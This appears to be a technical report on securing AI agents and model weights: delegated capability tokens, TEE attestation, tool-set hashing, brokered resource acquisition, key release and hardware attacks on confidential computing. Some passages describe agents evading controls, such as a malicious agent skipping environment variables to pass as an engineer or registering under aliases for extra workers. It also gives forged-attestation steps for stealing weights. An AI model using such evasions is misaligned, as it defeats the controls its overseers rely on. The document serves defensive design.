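| Parent token | None | The user's token for Atlas |

When Skyway asks an airline to hold two seats, the airline checks both signatures, starting with the user's. It can also make Skyway prove that it has the private key for the identity named in the token. The airline then compares the two tokens. Each limit in Skyway's must be no wider than the same limit in Atlas's:

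- permitted actions: Skyway's ⊆ Atlas's
- spending: $1,500 ≤ $5,000
- expiry: Skyway's no later than Atlas's.

If an attacker hijacks Skyway and raises its limit to $3,000, Atlas's signature no longer matches. If the attacker hijacks Atlas and has it sign a token for $6,000, the signature is valid, but the airline sees that $6,000 exceeds the user's limit. In both cases the airline can refuse without knowing anything about the models.

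None of these tokens allows payment. Once the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding reservations and issues new ones that allow payments of exact amounts. The permission to pay has to come from the user, because Atlas cannot pass on a permission it doesn't have.

The check on each chain misses one kind of overspending. Suppose Atlas authorises Skyway to spend $1,500 and Haven to spend $4,000. Each amount is below the $5,000 limit, but together they come to $5,500. The airline sees only Skyway's chain and the hotel sees only Haven's, so neither can detect the problem. Some central party, such as the user's bank, has to keep a running total.

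The services must also agree on what counts as narrower. Comparing $1,500 with $5,000 is easy, but an airline needs shared definitions to decide whether "hold flights" falls within "arrange a trip". Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that this depends on the field of use.

As with ordinary tokens, the user can wait for these to expire or rely on services to check for revocation. The airline can check every token in a chain, which lets the user stop all the agents by revoking Atlas's token, but each check adds delay. At 50 milliseconds a check, a chain of four tokens takes 200 milliseconds. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, so it does not show how well services would handle long chains or conflicting definitions.

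### Attesting the policy check and the tools

The policy check runs on the rented machine, so an administrator who could alter it could let every call through. This would violate tool-call integrity, which Forough and colleagues define as the property that nobody who controls the infrastructure can change a call or its arguments, and that calls leave the machine only if the intended policy allows them.

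The survey's outline of a protected agent puts the policy check, credentials and memory inside one attested TEE. Omega, one of the systems the survey covers, checks policy inside the TEE before a tool runs. In the running example, the launcher would measure both the policy check and its list of permissions. The repository service would issue a token only if the verifier recognised both hashes, so an administrator could not add the main branch to the list unnoticed.

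This design relies on the TEE keeping the administrator out and on the company having written the right list. It also protects only what happens on the machine. If the company's MCP server runs elsewhere, that server's administrator could receive a valid request to push to fix-318 and push to the main branch instead.

AttestMCP, another system in the survey, addresses that gap by attesting the tool servers, so the agent can check a server before sending it data or a token. This check doesn't establish that the content a server returns is safe. For example, an approved search tool could still fetch a malicious web page.

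There is still little evidence for combining these protections. Forough and colleagues find no broadly established framework that protects an agent from end to end. They also caution that much of the research concerns single requests to a model, and that its results apply only partly to agents that use tools.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates a program that runs on an ordinary laptop, obtains Amazon cloud credentials and records whether an engineer or an AI agent requested them. Apple's App Attest lets the credential service verify that the request came from an unaltered copy of the program. Amazon's log then shows which agent made a call and in which session, and a company can write rules that let the engineer, but not the agent, read certain files. However, the program recognises agents by the environment variables they set, and Steele notes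 that a malicious agent could start it without them. The program could then mistake the agent for the engineer, even though it had passed attestation.

### Certificates tied to a tool set

An agent can also gain new tools after it receives its certificate. Suppose the coding agent starts with a code generator and a test runner, then installs a web browser from a plug-in store. Its certificate remains valid because its identity hasn't changed. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation, and prevents it by including a hash of the complete tool set in the certificate:

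H = SHA-256(list of each tool's name, version, code hash and permissions)

Whenever the agent asks for a credential, a verifier computes H again from the current tool set and refuses the request if the result differs from the value in the certificate. Adding the browser changes H, so a person or organisation must authorise the agent again. Conversation history and user instructions are not in the list, so they can change freely. The verifier also checks the chain of certificates, any limits on the agent and whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

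Zhou assumes that attackers can take over some agents, create new ones and alter their tools, but cannot compromise the people and organisations that issue certificates. The basic version takes about 97 microseconds to verify a certificate. In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents and real model calls, the scheme added less than 0.02% overhead. It detected all seven attacks in those tests and raised no false alarms. The low overhead is plausible because a model call often takes seconds. The detection results are less informative, since a hash comparison will catch any change to the data it covers, and Zhou chose the attacks.

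The hash H covers the source code of open-source tools, but only the public description (name, version and interface) of closed-source tools. A supplier can therefore replace a closed-source tool's code without changing H. The verifier also needs an accurate account of the current tools, which should come from a trusted launcher and not from the agent's own software. The certificate is less useful when the tools include a Python interpreter, for the reasons discussed earlier.

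Zhou offers a way to check the model without special hardware. A verifier reruns a sample of recorded requests and compares the answers. If a substituted model gives noticeably different answers to a share ε of requests, it passes n random checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After n passes, the verifier can therefore conclude, with confidence 1 − α, that

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

With 100 passes and 95% confidence, the bound is about 3%. That is reassuring for ordinary work, but an attacker may need only one altered answer. The method also works better for some models than others. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they reproduced their answers.

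### Permissions acquired during a task

Some calls return new permissions. Suppose the bug appears only on Windows, and the company lets its agent spend $20 on a second server for testing. The agent is permitted to make the rental call, and the price is within the limit. But the provider's reply includes an administrator's password, and the new server is attached to an account that can read the company's other data. The policy check approved the rental with no information about the access the agent would receive.

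*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes quarantining whatever a tool call returns until a second decision approves it.

1. **Propose.** The agent asks to rent a server, and the system checks that the task allows this.
2. **Reserve.** The system sets aside the $20 so that another request cannot spend it.
3. **Dispatch.** It sends the order to the provider.
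4. **Quarantine.** A broker receives the password and stores it where the agent cannot reach it.
5. **Resolve.** The system asks the provider what the new server and its account can actually do.
6. **Activate.** It compares the answer with the limits of the task and with everything else the agent has acquired. If the result is acceptable, the agent receives a reference to the server, but never the password.

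In the example, the fifth step reveals the link to the company's other data, and the sixth blocks the server's activation. The broker also checks each later use of an approved server, in case the company has since withdrawn its permission.

A spending limit is a poor substitute for this process. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that registers under four names and receives four free workers when the task allows only one. In another example, the agent gets a refund but keeps the credential it bought. Their system therefore traces aliases to a single owner and counts all the agent's acquisitions together. It can also enforce a rule that the agent may read private data or publish to the internet, but not both. Checking each token separately would miss violations of this rule.

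In tests on prepared sequences of events, a reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected MCP calls to Docker, a system for running containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised container to start. These results show that the implementation follows its rules on known cases, but not how it would perform against an attacker who looks for new ones.

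The guarantees hold only if every acquisition passes through the broker and the provider gives authentic and complete answers about what it has supplied. Zhu and Wang checked 32 units of existing material from five sources, and no unit supplied all the information their activation step needs. The broker also has no control over a credential that the agent finds by chance. If the agent opens an old configuration file and sees a working password, there is nothing to quarantine, because no provider has delivered anything.

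### Standards at the end of 2026

NIST, the US standards agency, began its work on agent identity in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It asked how agents differ from other software and how existing standards might need to change, and received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update.

In its August post, which drew on those comments, NIST asks organisations to stop giving agents people's passwords and to give each agent its own identifier, tied to the user or system that operates it. This is easier inside a company than for consumers, because an online shop has no control over its customers' agents and may be unable to tell them from people. NIST also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a tool request more information from the user during a task. If the tool requests a password,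 the user may give an agent the means to impersonate them.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a post published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, an agent should have an identity distinct from its user's and be traceable to whoever launched it. Organisations should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. In the running example, the policy check determines the first and the model the second. Organisations should also keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. The principles are guidance, and NIST plans to follow them with a practice guide that includes tested example systems.

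Several standards already cover parts of this, and others are still drafts at the IETF:

| Standard or draft | Use in the running example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | Turns Mara's broad token into one for "billing" | Published in 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Lets a token specify "push to fix-318" instead of just "write" | Published in 2023 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets the company's login service vouch for Mara to the repository service's issuer | Draft adopted by the OAuth working group |
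| Transaction Tokens | Carry the original request's limits through a series of internal services | Draft adopted by the OAuth working group |
| WIMSE | Gives programs identities that work across different systems | Drafts from a dedicated working group |
| Agent Authorization Profile | Defines capability tokens for agents | Individual proposal |

When a working group adopts a draft, its engineers have agreed to develop it together, but the text can still change. Anyone may submit an individual proposal, and many never become standards. Subramanian and Sengupta base their tokens on the Agent Authorization Profile, so a company that built the holiday system now would rely on a format that other services may never accept. The narrow token for Mara's bug fix needs only the published standards, if the repository service supports them.

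## How can model weights be released only to approved machines?

The company cannot take back a decryption key once the rented machine has it, whereas the repository service in the running example can refuse the agent's next push. The company therefore has to decide whether the machine qualifies before sending the key, a step engineers call key release. Until then, the encrypted 140 GB weight file can be stored almost anywhere, because nobody can read it without the key.

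### From encrypted file to running model

The company runs a program on its own premises that generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt the weights, usually with AES-GCM, a cipher that also detects alterations. AES-GCM can safely encrypt only about 69 GB in one operation, so the program must split the file. With 1 GB pieces, it performs 140 operations, each with its own single-use number. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's limits, especially if a company uses one key for many models. The company then signs a manifest listing the hash of every piece.

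A key server stores keys and releases them according to written rules. It encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the server, and the company stores this "wrapped" data key beside the weights. If the company later replaces the master key, it has to re-encrypt only the 32-byte data key, not the 140 GB of weights.

When the rented machine starts, the release proceeds as follows:

1. The launcher downloads the encrypted weights and the wrapped key, then connects to the key server, which sends a challenge.
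2. The launcher generates a key pair for this exchange. It requests an attestation report that covers the challenge, the new public key and the reports from the GPUs.
3. The verifier checks the report, and the key server compares the result with its policy for this model.
4. If the policy allows the release, the key server unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the launcher's public key and sends it. The provider's network carries the message but cannot read it.
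5. The launcher decrypts the weights inside protected memory, checks them against the signed manifest and sends them to the GPUs over encrypted sessions.

The last step, copying the weights to the GPU, is slower on a protected machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured copy speeds of 3.5 GB a second with protection and 51.6 GB a second without it. At those speeds, copying 140 GB takes 40 seconds instead of about three. This delay occurs only when the model loads.

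Encrypted weights still need some protection, because a thief can copy them now and decrypt them later if somebody steals the key or breaks the cipher. The unencrypted original is an easier target, and it normally stays on the training servers after the company makes an encrypted copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The company can harden those servers and destroy the original as soon as the encrypted copy is ready, or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there, so that even its own staff never have access to readable weights.

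### Who controls the key server?

The model's owner writes the release policy. In the example, the company's policy might require launcher hash 88f4, a minimum firmware version on each processor, GPUs in confidential mode, and debugging switched off.

Anyone who can edit this policy can obtain the weights without attacking a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a model owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and adds their own account to the accounts allowed to decrypt them. Who can do this depends on where the key server is located.

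| Location | Advantage | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the company's account | Often has built-in support for checking attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the company's account |
| A server the company runs itself | The provider cannot edit the policy | The company's administrators, or an intruder who exploits a flaw in the server |
| A service inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | Anyone who breaks the TEE or the service |

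The company in the example distrusts its provider, so it runs its own key server. It has to write or install software that checks attestation reports correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider challenging. A service inside the TEE avoids the outside connection but has trouble storing its key, because some TEEs have no permanent storage. The service may have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory. If every copy stopped at once, nobody could decrypt the weights.

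The company should log each release so it can investigate unexpected ones. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit an agent that starts once a day, but not a service that adds machines whenever demand rises. The company could also require two administrators to approve every change to the policy.

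A common format for release terms would help a model owner whose customers use different key servers. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, which Help Net Security describes as an open standard for locking weights to approved hardware. It is one vendor's proposal, and its terms have no effect unless the key server and launcher enforce them.

### The threat model

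Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. They name three parties: the model owner, the data owner (whoever sends prompts) and the service provider. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. In the running example, the company owns both the model and the data, so the provider is the only other party it has to guard against.

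Some risks come with the components, and the company building the system adds others. It inherits flaws in processors and GPU firmware, parts that someone tampered with before delivery, and the risk that someone steals a key that signs attestation reports. The company can install patches quickly, but it cannot repair the chip. Its own mistakes might include a policy that still accepts a retired launcher, or a key server that releases keys to a TEE in debug mode. A key server that does not properly check a report's signature is worse, because an attacker can replace the launcher with a malicious program and still receive the key.

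### Protected and ordinary accelerators

The weights must also stay protected on the chips that run the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare accelerators that have their own TEE with ordinary accelerators attached to a TEE on the CPU.

| | Accelerator with its own TEE | Ordinary accelerator attached to a CPU's TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Data between CPU and accelerator | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
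| What keeps other software out | The accelerator's hardware | The CPU or the hypervisor |
| Proof of the accelerator's state | Its own signed report | No report of its own |
| Main attraction | Protects the weights along the whole path | Works with chips that lack confidential computing |

If the data key goes directly to an accelerator with its own TEE, software on the CPU never handles decrypted weights. In the running example, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights first, because the agent's harness needs that TEE's protection anyway, but a flaw in either TEE can then expose the weights.

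Engineers can attach an ordinary accelerator in two ways. The CPU or hypervisor can reserve it for the TEE, for instance by letting only certain processor cores communicate with it. Or they can place the accelerator inside a confidential virtual machine, which is simpler but means trusting that machine's whole operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator still needs its memory isolated and its debugging disabled. This approach may be enough for a company that trusts the data centre and mainly fears intruders in its own software, as with Anthropic's trusted loader. It is a poor choice for the company in the example, because the provider owns the wires between the chips.

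### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights. Level 4 is meant to withstand leading cyber-capable institutions and state-sponsored groups, and level 5 the most capable nation states. RAND recommends these levels for models with dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what it asks of TEEs at both levels:

- The TEE includes protection against physical attacks.
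- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and stays there.
- Only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed runs in the TEE, and the audit confirms that the code does not leak the weights.

At level 5, RAND also recommends a team that searches for unknown flaws in every component that protects the weights.

The first requirement depends on the chip, so the company in the running example can't control whether it is met. The example fails the second requirement because the company's key server is outside the TEE. It meets the third if auditors examine everything in the protected machine that handles the weights.

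More detailed requirements for level 5 are under development. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force has more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data centre operators. The first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), appeared in March and was updated in June. Its 43 controls build on NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The standard aims to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029 and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which organisations must plan years ahead.

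The standard's chapter on *Security Architecture* identifies gaps in current accelerators. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also rely on a TEE on the CPU to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection may reach the weights on the GPU. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC avoids this dependence by letting the accelerator control its own memory isolation and check the sequence of tasks it runs. The chapter adds that current products cannot stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations to extract data, the composition problem described earlier.

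In 2026, NIST published a separate draft on AI data centre security, SP 800-239, which does not replace RAND's levels. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations.

### Running a proprietary model on a customer's machines

Suppose the company now licenses its model to a bank that wants to run it in its own data centre. A cloud API would keep the weights secret, but the bank would have to send out its data. If the company handed over the weights instead, the bank could keep its data in-house but could also copy the model. NVIDIA published a reference architecture in 2026 that aims to protect both the weights and the data.

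The company delivers the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the key after checking attestation evidence from the bank's machine. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows the encrypted files to arrive inside the system image, on attached storage or as a download after start-up. The weights become readable only in protected CPU and GPU memory. The protected machine may hold temporary readable files, which it deletes when it shuts down.

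The architecture assigns separate responsibilities to each party, as NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* explains:

| Party | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the company) | Weights, contents of the system image, release policy | Access to the bank's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Data owner (the bank) | Who may use the model, where data goes, how long logs last | Readable weights or their key |
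| Platform operator (the bank's IT staff or a contractor) | Hardware, firmware updates, network and storage | Readable weights, keys or protected memory |
| Key-release authority | The key server and the approved measurements | Administrative access to the host or virtual machine, by default |

The same document lists the attacks that the design does and does not cover:

| Covered | Not covered |
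|---|---|
| A host administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory | Physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing or similar signals) |
| Theft of readable weights from a disk | Flaws in the model-serving software |
| Extraction of keys from a virtual machine's usual secret store | A dishonest or compromised administrator of the key server or attestation service |
| Standard debugging or administration tools attached to the protected machine | A malicious system image from the model provider |
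| | An application that records users' data |
| | An operator who switches the machine off |

Omitting physical attacks is a serious gap here because the bank has the machine in its own building, where the person the company most needs to keep away from its weights may be able to open the case. NVIDIA promises "absolute IP protection from the host" in a description of a related container architecture, but that claim is much stronger than the description's own threat model supports.

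The bank also takes a risk by running a system image that the company wrote. A malicious image could collect the bank's prompts, and the bank couldn't see this in the machine's memory because the memory is encrypted. The bank can limit the damage by controlling the machine's outbound network connections. NVIDIA expects the parties to agree on signed software, permitted connections and logging rules, and suggests source code review or independent audits where the stakes are higher.

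Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial service that uses the same kind of hardware mainly to protect customers' prompts and responses, including from Cohere. It lists similar remaining risks, such as side channels and deep physical access. Cohere also notes that some firmware from hardware and cloud suppliers is closed source. Attestation can show that this firmware is a genuine, known version, but customers cannot inspect what it does.

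### How much does GPU protection cost?

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that protected H100 GPUs lost 4 to 8% of their throughput, the amount of text they process per second. Forough and colleagues cite this figure. The loss shrank as the GPU processed more requests together and as inputs grew longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200, a later GPU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

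Other benchmarks vary more widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found almost no loss with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two smaller models, but these are shares of the protected machine's speed, whereas the table gives every loss as a share of the unprotected speed.

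| Benchmark | GPUs | Model, with parameters | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Yin and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Close to 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral, 7 billion | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 3% |
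| NVIDIA | B300 system | Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The two sources that report the lowest multi-GPU performance losses have a commercial interest in low figures. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor, and NVIDIA makes the chips. NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance in its headline, but the 14 throughput results beneath it average about 96%, a loss of 3.9%.

Software settings explain much of the variation. Asad and Grunseid found that protection barely slowed the GPU's calculations, but each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because it crossed an encrypted channel. One common serving program sent roughly 185 instructions for each step of text generation. This added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond step, making it about 50% longer. Most of the extra time disappears if the program records the whole sequence and sends it as one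 instruction. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Another delay arises when the program waits for each finished token to return from the GPU before starting more work. On a single B200, an unmodified serving program lost 34 to 39% of its throughput this way. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1% with software patches on a comparable single-GPU server. Wang and colleagues did not profile their system at this level, so it is unclear whether their larger losses have the same cause. They recommend reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. They also found that the larger model reached maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with protection and about 40 without it.

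A model that spans several GPUs slows down further, because the GPUs must encrypt what they send each other. Asad and Grunseid found that shared operations between GPUs ran about 10% slower. The effect on the whole system depends on how much time the GPUs spend communicating. The headline figures of 1.5% and 3% came from tests with inputs of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048.

A coding agent often does the reverse, reading several long files and then writing a short tool call. In a test closer to that pattern, with 32,000-token inputs and 256-token answers, four GPUs lost 14.5%, partly because some of the usual optimisations were off. A different model that divided its work with less communication lost only 1.9% on eight GPUs. The company would therefore have to measure its own agent before deciding how many machines to rent. Protecting training on eight GPUs causes a larger loss, of 10 to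 13%, because training involves more communication.

### Why protecting part of a model is riskier

Some designs keep only part of the computation inside a TEE. TEESlice, a system that Forough and colleagues describe, keeps the layers that contain the most private information in the TEE and runs the rest on an ordinary GPU. Other designs scramble the weights before sending them to the GPU, while a TEE on the CPU holds the information needed to unscramble the results. Both approaches let a company use fast GPUs that have no protection of their own.

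The attacker can then study everything that happens outside the TEE. Full protection relies on the hardware boundary and well-tested encryption to keep the weights secret. Partial protection also relies on the exposed part revealing nothing useful about the hidden part, over millions of requests. This is hard to guarantee, and designers have an incentive to simplify the scrambling because scrambling slows the model down. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that a performance shortcut in some of these designs let an attacker recover the protected weights.

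The finding does not apply to every partial-shielding design, but there is now less reason to take the risk. If a GPU with its own TEE can protect the whole model while reducing throughput by a few per cent, partial shielding mainly makes sense on hardware without one. The company should not rely on partial shielding for weights whose leak would cause it serious harm.

### Authentic weights, secret weights and genuine answers

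Key release keeps weights secret, but a customer like the bank may also want to know whether it received the company's real model and whether that model produced a particular answer. These claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are authentic | A valid signature from the company | Whether anyone else has a copy, and whether the model is safe |
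| The weights are secret | Encryption, key release and protected memory | Which model answered a given request |
| An answer came from these weights | A signed receipt, together with checked attestation | Whether the answer is correct |

An open-weight model is not secret, because anyone can download it, but it may still be authentic. NVIDIA describes a format for authenticating models, OpenSSF Model Signing, which covers a whole model with one signature. The signed bundle contains a hash of every file, including the settings and the tokenizer (the component that converts text into the units a model reads). The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that producers also sign statements about how they made a model. Users must still decide whether to trust the signer.

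The third claim matters when a service could save money by answering with a cheaper model. An IETF draft by Sharif lists this undisclosed substitution among the threats it addresses, and covers signatures on weights and individual outputs.

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt for each answer. Suppose the coding agent's harness sends the model a request containing a new random number. The serving software, running in a TEE, returns the answer with a receipt that contains the random number and hashes of the model, the request, the answer and the machine's attestation report. The company then makes these checks:

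1. It verifies the receipt's signature and the random number.
2. It hashes the request and answer it has, and compares the results with the receipt.
3. It compares the model's hash with the one it expects.
4. It has a verifier check the attestation report and confirm that the signing key belongs to the software in that report.

Without the fourth check, anyone with a signing key could produce a convincing receipt outside a TEE. Even with it, the model's hash comes from the serving software, which could hash one model and run another. The company therefore also has to know that the attested code hashes the weights it loads. The mathematical proofs in Anthropic's prototype don't require trusting the serving software, but they need far more computing time.

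Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover only the CPU's attestation. The draft forbids presenting one as evidence that a GPU was in confidential mode, so the company has to check the GPU reports separately. The current version supports Intel TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves but not AMD SEV-SNP. The draft is an individual proposal that expires in January 2027 unless its author renews it, and services don't have to adopt it.

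## Do the controls hold when the machine's operator is the attacker?

The company's key server relies on a chip's signed report to decide whether to release the weights, but the cloud provider owns that chip. How well the signature protects the weights from the provider depends on what the provider's staff can access. An administrator of the host software has far more power than a technician who can only copy disks, and anyone who can open the case has even more.

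| What the operator controls | What attestation still guarantees | What the operator can do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Disks and network | Genuine reports; secret weights, keys and tokens | Watch the size and timing of traffic, restore old disk copies, cut the connection |
| Host software as well | The same, unless the chip, its firmware or the virtual machine has an exploitable flaw | Observe how the machine uses memory, pause it or stop it |
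| Hardware as well | Nothing reliable, on the Intel and AMD server chips that researchers have tested | Extract secrets from protected memory, forge reports |

### Disks and networks

An attacker who can reach only the disks and the network sees the weights, tokens and tool calls only in encrypted form. Encryption doesn't hide how much data moves, or when. Each time the coding agent pushes a fix, a burst of data goes to the repository service. Over several weeks, an observer could work out how often the company fixes bugs and roughly how large the fixes are. The harness can hide the sizes by padding every message to the same length. At 64 KB a message, 200 calls averaging 5 KB grow from 1 MB to 12.8 MB, which a coding agent can easily handle. To hide the times as well, the harness would have to send messages on a fixed schedule, even when it has nothing to send.

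An operator can also restore an old copy of a disk. The attestation report covers the software that started, but not the age of its data. Suppose the harness keeps an encrypted record of withdrawn permissions on its disk. On Tuesday the company withdraws the agent's permission to rent servers. On Wednesday the operator restores Monday's disk and restarts the machine. The old record passes every check because it was genuine on Monday, so the agent can rent servers again. The operator could also start two machines from the same disk, each with the full $20 still to spend.

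The remedy, as with the harness's minimum version, is to store the latest state's number somewhere the operator cannot reset it. If the company's own server has recorded state 41, the launcher can refuse a disk that contains state 38. The server must also let only one machine use the latest state at a time. The repository token needs no such protection, because the repository service checks it against its own clock and records.

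No part of the scheme can make the provider keep the machine running. Intel states in a white paper on TDX that protecting a virtual machine against denial of service by the host is not a security objective. If the provider switches off the coding agent, the bug fix is late, but the token expires in the meantime, so the stoppage never extends the agent's access. A stoppage can do more harm if it interrupts an agent partway through a multi-step database change. Such an agent should group its changes so that they all take effect or none do. The company can also keep an account with a second provider.

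### Control of the host software

A TEE hides the virtual machine's memory from the administrator, but the administrator still decides when the machine runs and which physical memory and processor cores it uses. That control allows attacks through side channels such as timing.

These attacks have a long record. *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, 2020) built on an earlier attack that leaked data from SGX using only software. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a newer attack, TDXRay, which reconstructed prompts sent to a language model inside an encrypted virtual machine. In the running example, those prompts would contain the company's source code. Forough and colleagues identify side-channel leakage during text generation as an open problem for protected agents.

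Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with new firmware or microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel adds the corrected components to the set it trusts, operators install them, and relying parties can check a machine's attestation report for them. When a relying party raises the minimum version in its key-release policy, unpatched machines stop receiving keys.

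New firmware does not help if harmful code enters by a route the verifier never checks. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe its hardware and can contain small programs. The kernel runs these programs with access to all its memory, including the encrypted part. Researchers presented such an attack, BadAML, in 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for these tables, so a verifier could not distinguish a harmful table from an ordinary one. TDX firmware can measure the tables, so the company relying on the attestation should require their hashes or use a kernel that keeps such programs out of protected memory.

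### Access to the hardware

Data travels between a processor and its memory modules over the memory bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. Server TEEs encrypt this data deterministically, so the same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who sees the ciphertext repeat knows that the content has repeated, and can sometimes deduce a secret from this.

In autumn 2025, two research groups published three attacks that exploit this weakness. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

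| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 |
| Access assumed | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Intel attestation key | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

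Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that its interposer can be built from second-hand electronics. The extraction took less than 45 minutes, according to the Ritual engineer's assessment. The researchers then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

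Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory traffic instead of only watching it. Its interposer got past the software fixes that Intel and AMD had issued for BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team (KU Leuven, 2025).

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to current servers. The researchers spent at most about $1,000 on equipment that earlier work had estimated would cost about $170,000. They extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine with the highest trust status. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, which have a feature that hides the ciphertext from host software but leaves it visible on the memory bus. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

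### What a stolen attestation key allows

An extracted attestation key is more dangerous than reading protected memory once, because an attacker can use it anywhere. Suppose a technician has the attestation key of one genuine chip and a copy of the company's encrypted weights.

1. The technician contacts the company's key server from an ordinary computer and receives a challenge, 2e84.
2. The technician writes a report containing the approved register value, c3f5, and a hash of the challenge with the technician's own public key, then signs it with the stolen key.
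3. The verifier finds a certificate from the chip maker, a valid signature, the right challenge and approved software.
4. The key server encrypts the data key for the technician, who decrypts the 140 GB of weights.

The approved launcher never ran. Neither a fresh challenge nor binding the report to a connection helps, because the technician can answer the challenge at once and holds the matching private key. The issuer of repository tokens also accepts the forged report, and the technician can renew the token by forging a new report every ten minutes for as long as the task stays open. The repository service still enforces its own rules, so the technician cannot merge into the main branch without the required human review.

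Protected GPUs do not stop an operator from faking attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA report from another computer as their own and passed attestation while running the work without protection. In the running example, a hash in the CPU's report ties it to the GPU's report, but someone who can forge the CPU's report can put any hash in it.

The thief does not always have to open a machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret behind their attestation keys. AMD derives each of these keys from the secret and the firmware version. Anyone with the secret could therefore forge a report showing fully patched firmware and satisfy a release policy that requires a minimum version. The company would have to stop accepting that processor model.

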